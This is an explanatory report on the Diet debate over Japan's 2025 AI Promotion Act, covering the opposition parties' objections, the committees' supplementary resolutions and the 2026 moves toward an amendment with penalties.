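# Diet debate and opposition party positions on Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act

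## What the bill said and how it went through the Diet

Japan's two-house parliament, the Diet, enacted the AI Promotion Act, the country's first law devoted to artificial intelligence, on 28 May 2025. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), has 28 articles. The Act creates a headquarters of the whole Cabinet, under the prime minister, to steer AI policy, and requires the government to draw up a national AI plan. It bans no use of AI and carries no penalties. In *Japan's First "AI Law" Is Enacted*, the lawyers Yakura, Albagli and colleagues (2026) contrast it with the European Union's AI Act, which imposes wide duties and heavy fines. The largest opposition party, the Constitutional Democratic Party (CDP), thought the bill dealt inadequately with risk but voted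 for it. The Japanese Communist Party (JCP) and the smaller Reiwa Shinsengumi voted against it in the lower house committee.

### The government's case

The bill grew out of the AI System Study Group, an expert panel that the government set up in August 2024. The panel published a draft report that December. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer and panel member, writes in *Reading the New AI Law* (2025) that the panel's guiding idea was that the state should regulate by law only where it could not expect firms to deal with a risk voluntarily.

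A four-week public consultation drew 4,557 comments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Joint Meeting of the AI Strategy Council and AI System Study Group* (2025), about three quarters of the comments from individuals were about misinformation, regulation and similar concerns. Companies and associations asked the government to avoid excessive investigations and third-party certification. The panel approved its report on 4 February 2025, with edits that officials said did not change its substance. At the same meeting, the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, restated the aim of making Japan the most "AI-friendly" country in the world. One panel member, unnamed in the minutes, said that the state's duty to protect lives and rights could sometimes outweigh short-term innovation.

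The government summarized its reasons for the bill on one slide for the Diet, the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the AI Bill*. The first reason was that Japan had fallen behind in AI. Private investment in AI in 2023 was about $0.7 billion in Japan, twelfth in the world, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. The second reason was public unease about AI. The slide's figures on AI use came from a survey by the communications ministry, and its figures on attitudes came from a 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG.

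| Share of respondents | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals using generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies using generative AI at work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| Think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| Think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

The government concluded from these numbers that Japan needed a new law, in addition to the Criminal Code and industry-specific laws, to promote innovation while responding to risk. The 77% figure is awkward for a bill with no prohibitions. Japanese respondents were more likely to want regulation than people in the other three countries, but the figure doesn't show what kind they wanted or whether guidelines would satisfy them.

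The government treated the unease largely as an obstacle to adoption. It set out its reasoning most plainly in the Cabinet Office's *Explanatory Material for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau* (2025), a January briefing for the office that vets government bills before they reach the Diet. The briefing attributes Japan's low use of AI mainly to fear of risks such as copyright infringement and to poor understanding of its uses. It cites a poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than worry, while about 70% of those who had not used it felt more worry than hope. The briefing concludes that the government has to relieve this worry in order to spread AI. The poll is weak evidence for that conclusion, since using AI may be what made people less worried. Still, the argument explains why the bill put its safeguards inside a law about promotion.

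### The provisions in dispute

Article 3 sets out the basic principles. Its second paragraph commits Japan to keeping its own capacity for AI research and raising the competitiveness of its AI industry, and describes AI as "an important technology from the perspective of national security". The January briefing explains that this is because AI, like rockets or satellite positioning, is a dual-use technology that a country can turn from civilian to defence purposes. The Act neither authorises nor restricts any particular military use, though the JCP wanted a ban.

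The fourth paragraph deals with harm. It names crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as things that AI may facilitate when people develop or use it "for wrong purposes or in inappropriate methods", and adds a general category of harm to citizens' peaceful lives and to their rights and interests. The government must respond with measures such as ensuring transparency in how AI is developed and used. The briefing gives examples of what the drafters had in mind:

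- training a model on virus-writing data so that people without expertise can produce malware
- knowingly training on a pirate site and taking no steps to stop the model from copying existing works
- cloning someone's voice for fraud
- an employee typing customers' details or trade secrets into a system without knowing who will receive them

The Act contains none of these examples. Article 3 creates no offence and does not sort uses of AI by how dangerous they are, which is the core of a risk-based approach.

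Article 7 contains the main duty on business. It covers "AI business operators" (*katsuyō jigyōsha*), a category that includes firms that develop AI products, provide them or merely use AI in their work. Operators are to "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries through AI, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Research institutions under Article 6 and citizens under Article 8 need only endeavor to cooperate. According to the briefing, the wording is firmer for business because firms carry AI from research into society.

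If an AI service harms its users and the firm behind it refuses the government's request for an explanation, the firm has failed in a legal duty, provided the request counts as one of the government's measures. The Act attaches no consequence to that failure. Under the Act, officials cannot fine the firm, order it to comply, suspend the service, enter premises or seize records. They can advise the firm again, but the firm can ignore the advice. If the underlying conduct broke another law, such as one on privacy or fraud, the authorities could use their powers under that law. Kyodo News, in *Japan's 1st law to promote safe AI use, development enacted* (2025), reported that the government could "require" businesses to cooperate in investigations, which would be misleading if it had not added that the law stipulates no penalties. Fukuoka regards the duty to cooperate as little more than a statement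 of principle.

The legal basis for the investigations is Article 16, which requires the government to collect information on trends in AI, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of AI has infringed citizens' rights, and consider countermeasures. The government then uses the results to give "guidance, advice" and information to research institutions, operators and others, or to take "other necessary measures". Article 16 gives it no means of compelling anyone to answer, though much of the reporting called this a power to investigate. The Japanese word, *chōsa*, can mean either an investigation or a survey, and the official translation uses "research and studies".

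Several press reports went further and said the government could publish the names of offending companies. The claim predates the bill. On 20 January, Jiji Press, in *Names of Malicious Operators to Be Published* (2025), cited officials in reporting that the government planned to allow this and had decided against penalties and improvement orders. On the day of enactment, a wire story in Yeni Şafak that drew on Jiji, *Japan passes AI law targeting misuse risks* (2025), still said the law let authorities name companies.

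The Act has no provision for naming companies. It mentions making something public only once, in Article 18, which requires the prime minister to publish the national AI plan. The January briefing lists public warnings about cases that may infringe people's rights among the uses of Article 16, but doesn't mention company names. Fukuoka thinks it conceivable that the government would name a malicious operator under Article 16 to protect the public. That is a reasonable interpretation of "provide information" or "other necessary measures", and a warning about a dangerous service might be useless without the service's name. But the Act sets no test for when the government may name a company and gives the company no right to be heard first.

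The Act omits penalties partly because of fears that they would chill innovation. Fukuoka gives another reason, which is that AI has too many uses for one set of sanctions. In his view, medical AI belongs under the law on medical products and AI in cars under the law on road vehicles, where legislators can weigh the interests in each field. He therefore rejects the complaint that a law without penalties must be ineffective. However, he concedes that some of these sectoral laws have not caught up with AI, and his defence holds only where another law already covers the harm. Nakayama (2025), in *Trends and Essential Issues in Japan's Science and Technology Law and Policy on AI*, questions the innovation argument because firms may also hold back when they cannot tell what is legal or what precautions they must take. The Act also leaves open who is liable when an AI product injures someone.

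The last disputed provision is the review clause, supplementary provision 2. It requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and other social and economic changes, and to take "required measures" if it finds them necessary. The clause sets no deadline, whereas Japan's personal information law, as Fukuoka notes, has a review every three years. In January the Cabinet Office had described a more specific clause to the Legislation Bureau, under which the government would consider its response, including legislation, if AI risks not yet apparent emerged or looked likely to emerge. The enacted clause mentions neither emerging risks nor new legislation. It allows stricter rules later but does not require them. In August 2026 the Act still had no penalties, according to One Asia Lawyers' *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026), although the Cabinet's national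 AI plan, adopted that July, promised "active and constant" review of the system.

### From submission to entry into force

The Cabinet submitted the bill on 28 February 2025. In each house of the Diet, a bill normally goes first to a standing committee, whose members question ministers, can propose amendments and vote on the text. The full house then votes. An ordinary bill becomes law when both houses have passed it. The AI bill went to the Cabinet Committee of the House of Representatives, the lower house, and later to the Cabinet Committee of the House of Councillors, the upper house.

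A committee that approves a bill may also adopt a supplementary resolution (*futai ketsugi*), a list of requests to the government about how to carry out the law. Both committees did so for this bill. The House of Representatives Cabinet Committee's *Supplementary Resolution on the AI Bill* (2025) opens by asking the government to bear a series of points in mind when it puts the Act into effect. The House of Councillors' *Supplementary Resolution on the AI Bill* asks the government to take "appropriate measures" on a separate list of points. Neither resolution changes the bill or places any duty on companies. The government could disregard them without breaking the law, though Diet members could press ministers about it afterwards. For an opposition party, a request in a resolution is therefore much weaker than an amendment, but usually much easier to get.

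The date of the lower house committee's vote on the bill is uncertain. *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (Japan Press Weekly, 2025) gives 18 April. The government's copy of the committee's supplementary resolution is dated 24 April, and committees usually adopt such resolutions straight after voting on a bill. The vote is more likely to have been on 18 April, because the Japan Press Weekly article is dated 20 April. The date on the resolution may be that of the full lower house's vote, which took place on 24 April according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence-Related Technologies*, but this is a guess.

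The upper house took up the bill in a full sitting on 16 May, as shown in a photograph in The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). The chamber's Cabinet Committee adopted its resolution on 27 May, and the full house passed the bill by majority vote the next day, completing its enactment.

The government promulgated the Act on 4 June 2025, and most of it took effect immediately, including the principles, the duty to cooperate and Article 16. The chapters on the AI plan and the Cabinet-level headquarters took effect on 1 September, because the drafters expected both to need preparation and had allowed up to three months for it.

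## What the opposition parties objected to

The CDP did not dispute the government's aims. Its *Diet Report 2025*, an account of its year in parliament, repeats both of the government's reasons for the bill. But the party said the bill fell short on risk. For example, the bill did not state that people should develop and use AI in a human-centred way, and it specified no measures against deepfake pornography (sexual images of real people made or altered with AI without their consent). The JCP objected that the bill left the military free to use AI.

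### Human-centred AI

In Japanese policy, "human-centred" refers to the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which the government published in March 2019. Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University, sat on the council that drew up the principles and later on the expert panel behind the bill. Hirano (2025) quotes a passage explaining that under the human-centred principle, people should not come to depend too heavily on AI and nobody should use AI to manipulate their decisions. The quotation appears in *The AI Bill and the AI System Study Group*, his slides for a talk about two weeks after the Cabinet submitted the bill. The passage describes literacy education and similar arrangements to prevent such dependence and manipulation only as "desirable".

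Hirano's own worries suggest more concretely what such a principle might be for. He warned against letting AI systems select job applicants, because their sellers can show correlations but not causes, and often keep their methods secret. He also wanted Japanese public bodies to learn from two American court cases. That warning matters more because the Act directs the national government to actively use AI in its own administration.

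In the first case, a school district in Houston dismissed teachers or let their contracts lapse because of low scores from a commercial algorithm. The vendor treated the source code as a trade secret, so the teachers could not check their scores. In 2017 a federal court held that this could violate their right to due process. In the second case, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to detect fraudulent claims. Hirano says 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. In 2019 an appeals court allowed the claimants' lawsuit against officials to proceed.

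The CDP's report did not cite these cases or propose wording for the missing human-centred principle. Adding the principle to Article 3 would have affected both the government and AI business operators, because Article 4 requires the government to make AI policy in line with the basic principles in Article 3, and Article 7 requires operators to act in line with them. It would probably not have given anyone in the position of the Michigan claimants a right to sue.

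The party's report records no government reply on this point. The best reply available was in the bill. Article 3 calls for transparency in how people develop and use AI, which the Houston teachers lacked. Article 13 requires the government to draw up guidelines that follow the spirit of international norms. The best known of these norms, the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, call for human-centred values.

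That meets part of the complaint. But the government writes the guidelines and can change them without the Diet's approval, whereas changing a principle in the statute would require a new vote. The CDP got only a reference to the 2019 principles in the committees' non-binding supplementary resolutions.

### Deepfake pornography

The harms that Article 3 names do not include sexual images. The opposition was evidently not alone in worrying about them. The government gave its clearest answer on the subject to Toshiko Takeya of Komeito, a party in the ruling coalition, in the upper house's Cabinet Committee on 27 May 2025. Takeya had asked whether the bill contained measures that could stop people from possessing AI-generated child pornography, or from sharing it and other private sexual images made with AI.

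Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, replied for the government. *How to Respond to Sexual Deepfakes under the AI Act*, from Kokkai Marugoto Navi, quotes part of the exchange from the minutes and summarizes the rest. Kiuchi relied on three existing laws: the Penal Code, the child pornography law and the law against revenge pornography. He said that where these were hard to apply and someone's rights were at risk, the government could investigate under Article 16 of the AI Act and then offer guidance, advice and information.

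Each of the three laws has gaps when the picture is a fake:

- **Penal Code.** Prosecutors can charge someone who distributes obscene images, but the offence depends on how explicit the picture is, whether or not the person in it consented. Defamation law protects the person's reputation, but prosecutors need a complaint from the victim. Neither offence covers someone who makes a picture purely for private use.
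- **Child pornography law.** This law covers possession as well as distribution. It defines a child as a person under 18, so a picture of a child who does not exist generally falls outside it. A real child's face on an AI-generated body is a harder case, because a court has to decide whether the picture shows that child's body.
- **Revenge pornography law.** The Diet passed this law in 2014 to deal with genuine pictures that former partners had leaked. It covers sexual images that someone photographed or filmed of the victim, which is a poor fit for a fake made from an ordinary portrait.

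A case in which a teenager puts a classmate's face from a school photograph on a generated nude body could therefore present difficulties under all three. Kiuchi's fallback for such cases, Article 16, might help if the government can identify the company behind an app that "undresses" people and the company is willing to cooperate. It would do little about a picture that an anonymous user has already posted, because it includes no power to order a website to remove anything. According to Kokkai Marugoto Navi, an unofficial guide to Diet proceedings, Kiuchi also did not say how quickly a victim could expect removal or other relief, or what findings would lead the government to propose new legislation.

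Kiuchi accepted that existing law might not cover some deepfake cases but offered only investigation and advice for them, which comes close to conceding the CDP's point. A reasonable argument for keeping a deepfake offence out of this bill is that a criminal ban belongs in criminal law, where it can apply whatever software the offender used. But Kiuchi did not propose a new ban elsewhere either.

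### The lack of penalties

It is unclear which opposition members, if any, pressed Kiuchi on the lack of penalties. The CDP did not list it among the bill's faults in its Diet report, and the JCP's speeches, as Japan Press Weekly reported them, were about weapons. In August 2026, *Generative AI Regulation Gutted* (2026), an article in the JCP's newspaper Akahata, attacked new government principles for companies that develop or provide generative AI because they had neither legal force nor penalties. The article is about a different document and does not show what the party told the Diet in 2025.

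Before the bill passed, some members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) wanted to penalize unscrupulous AI developers, but the government decided against it, according to The Japan News' *AI Bill* (2025), an English version of a March editorial in the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper. The editorial called the planned regulation insufficient, asked whether developers would follow guidance that the government could not enforce, and urged the ruling and opposition parties to consider revising the bill.

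The paper gave two main examples of abuse. Fraudsters had flooded social media with videos in which AI imitations of famous people promoted fake investments. When the government consulted the public on its energy plan, it received a record 40,000 submissions, about 4,000 of which apparently came from opponents of nuclear power who had used AI to produce them in bulk.

Neither example gives much reason to penalize developers. Investment fraud is already a crime, and the fraudsters committed it, not the developers. The campaigners may not have broken any law. To fine the company whose software they used, the government would need to show that the company had a duty to prevent such use, and the bill created no such duty. The Yomiuri also traced the problems mainly to a 2018 change in copyright law that lets developers train AI on protected works without permission, though copyright has little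 to do with either example.

Its question about enforcement is harder to dismiss, because companies that profit from a harmful product have a reason to ignore advice, and those are the companies the government most needs to influence.

The government, by contrast, worried that strict rules would hold back a country already behind in AI. After the law passed, the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the AI Act* (2025) presented it as a model for the world that would balance innovation and risk in line with international guidelines. The government's reliance on existing laws to deal with serious harm is hardest to defend in cases like deepfakes, where Kiuchi himself expected gaps.

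Nakayama, who teaches at Waseda University, agrees that leaving out penalties helps protect Japan's research capacity and competitiveness. But he objects that unclear duties can also deter companies, leading them to drop products that would have been legal. He notes that specialists in self-driving cars and medical AI are working on liability for injuries in their own fields. Companies whose products fall outside those fields have little guidance.

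Nakayama says only that he cannot rule out an effect on innovation, and he cites no company that has held back. If he is right, his argument counts against simply adding penalties as well as against the government's approach. Fines for breaching duties as loosely defined as those in Article 7 would make a cautious company more nervous. If the duties were clearer, the company would know what the law required, and penalties would be less likely to deter it from lawful work. In November 2026, the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft amendment that would introduce penalties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

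### Military use

The JCP objected to the passage in Article 3 that describes AI as important for national security. On 18 April 2025, before the lower house committee voted, JCP member Tetsuya Shiokawa linked the passage to a December 2023 agreement between Japan and the United States to jointly research AI for uncrewed aircraft that would fly with next-generation fighter jets. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, one of Japan's largest defence contractors, had presented a concept for uncrewed aircraft that could carry offensive weapons. Shiokawa called this a dangerous development. Masanori Kegoya, a senior Defence Ministry official, replied that the ministry had not yet determined what the aircraft would be able to do.

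Shiokawa then raised the example of an AI-piloted drone that the US Air Force had designated a fighter that March. He said its AI pilot carried out tasks such as selecting targets by itself, supposedly under rough human instructions. He argued that Japan, which renounces war in Article 9 of its constitution, could not accept joint development of such technology, and he demanded a ban on AI in lethal weapons.

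Kiuchi answered that the government did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Shiokawa replied that the issue went beyond whether a weapon was fully or partly autonomous, and that the government should declare that it would not use AI for any military purpose. Japan Press Weekly, which reported the exchange, is sympathetic to the JCP, and its account ends with Shiokawa's reply.

Kiuchi's assurance was much narrower than the demand. A "fully autonomous weapon" usually means one that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. An aircraft that chooses its own targets after a person gives it rough instructions might not qualify, so Japan could help build one without breaking his assurance.

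A complete ban would also have gone against the position Japan takes abroad. In a January 2025 briefing, *The Current State of International Discussions on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Japan's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva describes an effort to balance humanitarian concerns against security. The delegation supports clearer international rules for these weapons, but it sees both merits and risks in the military use of new technology.

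Satoshi Inoue, a JCP member of the upper house, returned to the subject in committee on 27 May, when he called for the bill itself to prohibit military use of AI. According to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025), he suggested that Japan might already be introducing military AI. That year, the government had budgeted for the first time for attack drones for the Ground Self-Defense Force, Japan's army. The army's chief of staff, Yasunori Morishita, had said in February that AI and uncrewed technology would change combat dramatically and that the army would move towards greater lethality.

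The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had also spoken of improving "our lethality" after meeting his Japanese counterpart in March. Inoue asked whether the Defence Ministry would let the army become more lethal in line with Hegseth's remarks. Kegoya did not deny it and replied that greater lethality would be one factor in reducing Japan's own casualties.

Inoue argued that the bill would pave the way for AI weapons that could find, identify and kill enemies. The evidence he and Shiokawa cited suggests the bill mattered less than he claimed. The joint research agreement was more than a year old, and the government had budgeted for the drones before the bill became law. Rejecting the bill would not have stopped either, though an explicit ban might have. The JCP's demand for one therefore made sense, even though its fears about one phrase in Article 3 were probably exaggerated. The government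 did not explain in either exchange why a general AI law should leave military use unrestricted.

### Reiwa, Ishin and the Democratic Party for the People

Reiwa Shinsengumi's reasons for opposing the bill are unclear. Japan Press Weekly names the party alongside the JCP in its reports on both houses but does not explain its position. Reiwa may have shared the JCP's concern about weapons, but it could equally have objected to the bill's treatment of copyright, jobs or penalties.

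There is equally little information on the Japan Innovation Party (Ishin) and the Democratic Party for the People. Neither the CDP's report nor Japan Press Weekly's articles describe the two parties' questions to ministers, so it is uncertain whether either party wanted the bill to do more to promote AI. The lower house committee's supplementary resolution includes requests consistent with that view, such as giving due weight to the benefits of AI and developing Japanese-language models. But the committee adopted the list as a whole, and the text does not identify who proposed each item.

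## What the supplementary resolutions asked for and what followed

The two committees' supplementary resolutions include requests that address both complaints in the CDP's Diet report, about human-centred AI and deepfake pornography. Neither resolution takes up the JCP's demand for a ban on military AI or mentions weapons or defence. The resolutions do not bind the government, set deadlines or require it to report back to the Diet.

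The lower house committee made 15 requests in April 2025, and the upper house committee made 20 in May. The upper house committee evidently worked from the earlier text, because it kept ten items word for word or nearly so. It reached 20 by splitting two items in half and adding three new ones.

| Subject | Lower house item | Upper house item | What the upper house committee changed |
|---|---|---|---|
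| Jobs and inequality | none | 4 | New |
| Deepfake pornography | 4 | 5 | Added education and a lighter burden on victims who file complaints |
| Japanese-language AI and support for research | 5 | 6 and 8 | Split in two; added help for expansion abroad |
| Data centres | none | 9 | New |
| Use of AI by government and business | 8 | 11 | Added a warning against careless staff cuts |
| Discrimination, false information and transparency | none | 12 | New |
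| Investigating and advising companies | 9 | 13 and 14 | Split in two; added overseas firms and faster information-gathering |
| Intellectual property | 15 | 20 | Added emphasis on protecting rights holders |

The new item on jobs asks the government to study how AI affects employment, support new industries and promote retraining. The new item on data centres asks the government to plan them around the electricity supply and look at how they can coexist with their neighbours, who may lose sunlight or be exposed to waste heat. Item 12 asks the government to promote technology that reduces discrimination and false information, and to encourage AI business operators to be transparent and prevent inappropriate output.

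### The requests about risk

Item 1 is identical in both resolutions. The committees asked the government to make respect for human dignity a precondition for developing and using AI, on the basis of the 2019 *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. They also asked the government to promote research on AI alignment, which they described as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes.

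On deepfake pornography, the lower house committee asked for strict enforcement of existing laws, protection for victims and stronger requests to website administrators to delete illegal material. It singled out images of children. The upper house committee's addition about complaints has some practical value in defamation cases, which require a complaint. But stricter enforcement and deletion requests only help where a picture is already illegal, and existing laws may not cover the hardest cases. For those, the committees asked the government to consider how to make its measures more effective and then do what was necessary.

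The committees dealt with the lack of penalties less directly, and neither resolution uses the word "penalties". The lower house committee asked the government to consider "effective" measures against operators that ignore its guidance on matters that could create serious risks. The upper house committee dropped the limit to serious risks and added overseas firms, and it asked for closer international cooperation in dealing with them. Adding overseas firms was sensible because, as both committees noted, most generative AI services used in Japan come from abroad. "Effective measures" could mean fines, but could also mean publishing a company's name or refusing to buy its products.

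Lower house item 14, repeated as upper house item 19, is the closest the Diet came to endorsing a risk-based approach. If a new risk emerges that existing laws and guidelines cannot easily handle, the committees want the government to consider measures that include regulation, with stricter rules for greater risks. This restores part of the more specific review clause that the drafters had dropped. Unlike that clause, it does not cover risks that only look likely to emerge.

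The last item, on intellectual property, asks the government to consider its response to infringements of copyright and similar rights, including new legislation if necessary. It also covers publicity rights, which let well-known people control the commercial use of their name or likeness.

Most of these requests are to "consider" an issue. In four items of the lower house resolution, all about risk, the committee asked the government to consider an issue and then take any measures that prove necessary. These items cover deepfakes, uncooperative operators, new risks and intellectual property. The government could consider penalties, decide against them, and still have done what the committee asked.

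### The requests about promotion

The committees were more direct in asking the government to promote AI. In item 2 of both resolutions, they asked it to give full weight to both the benefits of adopting AI and minimising risk when it writes its national plan and guidelines. In other items, they asked it to support Japanese-language models, remove barriers to start-ups and secure enough public and private investment.

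Two requests would limit what the government asks of companies. When it investigates or advises operators, it should respect their trade secrets and avoid excessive burdens or demands for disclosure. It should also cut duplicate reporting by letting companies that file reports under the Hiroshima AI Process reuse them to meet duties under Japanese law. The Process is a G7 initiative that Japan launched in 2023, and it includes a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

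Lower house item 9 shows the difference in tone. Its first sentence tells the government to take care not to overburden operators, while its second only asks the government to consider what to do about operators that ignore it. The two aims can also conflict, because finding out whether a system is dangerous may require information that its developer would rather keep secret.

### Early steps

The government met some requests within months. Both committees had asked for the early creation of an expert body to advise the new AI headquarters, with members who understood the ethical, legal and social issues. The Cabinet Office's minutes show that the body first met on 19 September 2025, less than three weeks after the headquarters was created. The 16 members present were mostly academics, lawyers and executives, and none came from a trade union or a victims' group. The resolutions probably made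 little difference here, because the government had an AI Strategy Council before the Act.

Some members raised the same concerns as the opposition. According to the Cabinet Office, Yuko Harayama wanted the national AI plan to list dependence on AI and emotional manipulation among the risks at the second meeting, on 4 November. The 2019 principles contain much the same warnings. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, said the government needed to monitor whether companies followed its guidelines. The education ministry listed research on the safety of generative AI among its plans, which fits the request about alignment, though the minutes do not connect the two.

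On 19 December, the headquarters adopted the guidelines required by Article 13. The AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body that evaluates AI models, describes the guidelines' purpose in its *AI Safety Factsheet 2025* (2026) as encouraging voluntary action by everyone involved with AI. It also reported that 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese companies, had filed reports under the Hiroshima framework by March 2026.

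The most direct link between a resolution and later policy work is on intellectual property. The copy of the lower house resolution on the prime minister's office website is marked as reference material and appears to come from the papers of the government's panel on AI and intellectual property. If so, the panel's members were given the committee's request. By November 2025 the panel was discussing what AI companies should disclose and how to combine law, technology and contracts to protect creators. But it had already published an interim report in May 2024, so the resolution can only have added to work already under way.

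Both committees also asked for constant review of the Act, the national plan and the guidelines. The plan that the Cabinet adopted in July 2026 promised this, but "constant review" is a common phrase in Japanese policy documents, so the shared wording is weak evidence that the resolutions influenced the plan. In *Comments on the Draft AI Basic Plan*, the Japan Association of New Economy (2026) complained that the government had given the public less than a week to respond to the draft. The business group asked for about a month and said it had made the same complaint about the Article 13 guidelines.

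### The ruling party returns to penalties

In April 2026 the LDP's subcommittee on AI and Web3 called on the government to study penalties for companies that ignore its requests for information. According to the Miami Herald's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* (2026), a translated wire report, the subcommittee's main concerns were deepfakes and overseas AI services that had produced images and videos resembling Japanese anime and manga characters without permission. It wanted operators to explain how they prevented such output, what they did with training data and what they had done to correct problems.

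The Liberal Democratic Party published the final version as *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) on 19 May. It asks the Cabinet Office to examine more effective measures, including penalties, against "malicious" operators that do not comply with requests under Article 16. The party mainly argues that the United States, Europe and China have wider powers to obtain information from AI companies, and that Japan must not know less than they do in an emergency. It also rejects the usual practice of waiting for serious harm before drafting a law. On that point the party went further than the Diet committees, which had asked for regulation to be considered only after a new risk had emerged.

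The white paper also covers the subject of the committees' last item. It calls on the government to make more use of Article 16 against services that frequently generate infringing works. It also calls on ministries to publicise that unauthorised AI imitations of performers' voices can violate publicity rights, and to keep discussing whether new legislation is needed.

The call for penalties closely matches what the committees had asked the government to consider a year earlier, but it probably did not originate with them, since some LDP members had wanted penalties before the bill passed. According to the white paper, a related proposal, that developers of AI important to society should report on their safety arrangements, goes back to the party's 2024 white paper. The subcommittee had also heard directly about newer problems when it questioned TikTok's Japanese arm about Seedance 2.0 in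 February 2026 and met groups worried about AI voices in April.

### The draft amendment

The government began a formal review of the Act in October 2026, when a seven-member working group first met. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government Working Group Drafts Revision of the AI Act* (2026), from a little-known news site that quotes the group's papers at length, reports that members thought Article 16 worked in some respects and failed in others. They objected that the article is written for cases in which someone's rights have already been infringed. It is less clear whether officials can ask for a report when harm is only possible. The upper house committee had wanted the government to detect both actual and possible accidents early.

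The group had a draft outline by 18 November. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Draft Outline for Revising the AI Act* (2026), the outline recorded that some companies had not cooperated with the government's inquiries under Article 16. It did not name the companies or the inquiries, so it is hard to tell how serious the refusals were, but they are the first good evidence for the Yomiuri's doubts about unenforceable guidance.

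The outline proposes to put five things into law:

- a duty on certain AI providers to take safety measures
- a duty to report serious harm and to answer the government's requests for information
- a government power to issue recommendations and orders
- penalties for breaking the reporting duty or disobeying an order
- a larger role for the AI Safety Institute

The group calls the penalties "indirect". If a company released a model without adequate safeguards against helping terrorists make a chemical weapon, the government could not punish it for that alone. The company would risk a penalty only if it then refused to report to the government or failed to act when told to fix the problem.

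The duties would apply only to providers of AI capable enough to play a central role in serious harm, such as large cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The group also had in mind AI that behaves in unexpected ways. Overseas providers would be covered if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent. The group had not yet decided how capable a model would have to be for the duties to apply.

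This is close to the regulation the committees had described, with stricter rules for a risk that existing law cannot handle and a way to deal with uncooperative and foreign firms. The outline also reflects the committees' concern for business, with commitments to protect trade secrets, fit in with other countries' rules and avoid duplicate paperwork. At a hearing on 11 November, the Japanese arm of the AI company Anthropic had asked the government to count reports under the Hiroshima framework towards any new legal duty, much as the committees had requested. Google had opposed any obligations that would apply before a company releases a model.

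The resemblance does not show that the resolutions caused the amendment, because the working group's founding papers give a different reason: growing concern that misuse or unexpected behavior of advanced AI could endanger lives. The LDP's white paper had cited events after the Act passed, including Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public because it could find large numbers of unknown software flaws. The legal basis for the review was the Act's review clause.

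The working group is also linked to the LDP through three of its seven members, Ikegai and the lawyers Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura, who belonged to the working group listed in the white paper's appendix. The resolutions may have made the change easier to justify, since both committees had already asked the government to consider something like it, but the LDP and the events of 2026 are the more likely causes.

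On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel presented an outline of the bill. According to Jiji Press, the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, and the government intends to submit it to the Diet soon. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year and on-site inspections. Those figures come from a small technology website and need confirmation.

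### What the amendment leaves out

The draft does little for victims of deepfake pornography. The working group thought it inappropriate to address AI risks in general through a single law and left the rest to existing laws and guidelines. The new duties would probably not apply to a company running an app that "undresses" people, because such an app doesn't need a model capable of helping a terrorist. In April the LDP had cited deepfakes as a reason for penalties, but by November the proposed penalties were aimed at other dangers. Police may still have enforced existing laws more strictly, and officials may have sent more deletion requests, since neither depends on the AI Act.

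The Diet has amended the election law to address deceptive images in elections. From 1 March 2027, anyone who distributes online election material containing AI-generated or AI-altered images or video will have to label it as such. The communications ministry's *Outline of the Election Law Amendment* exempts minor alterations and pictures, such as cartoons, that nobody would mistake for real footage. Large online platforms will have to take steps to reduce harm to the fairness of elections and publish a yearly report on those steps.

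The new rule fits the upper house committee's request for action on false information and transparency, although the committee had asked for better technology and for precautions by AI operators, and did not mention elections. The rule would be a poor model for dealing with sexual deepfakes. A label can stop voters from believing that a candidate said something she did not, but it does much less for someone whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake.

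The government has meanwhile continued to promote AI. In July 2026 the Diet revised the privacy law to make it easier to use personal data in AI development (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development*, 2026). The government now plans to review more than 16,000 laws and other rules to remove obstacles to the use of AI, according to Ziegler's *Japan Plans Sweeping Legal Reforms for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June, Ochiai, Nakamuro, Ashizawa and colleagues, who sit on the government's council for regulatory reform, argued in *Opinion on Regulatory Reform for the AI Era* (2026) that modernising the rules should also include new or stronger ones where the risk called for them.

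## How the parties voted and why the bill passed

The bill won its votes easily. Japan Press Weekly names the parties that voted for and against it in the lower house committee, and The Japan News names those that supported it in the final upper house vote. The best source for the full lower house vote is the appendix to the CDP's Diet report, which lists the groups that opposed each bill in each house.

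| Party or group | Lower house committee, 18 April | Full lower house, 24 April | Full upper house, 28 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDP and Komeito | For | Not opposed | For |
| CDP | For | For | For |
| Ishin | For | Not opposed | For |
| DPP | Not named | Not opposed | For |
| JCP | Against | Against | Against |
| Reiwa | Against | Against | Against |
| Yushi no Kai (independents) | Not named | Not opposed | No such group |
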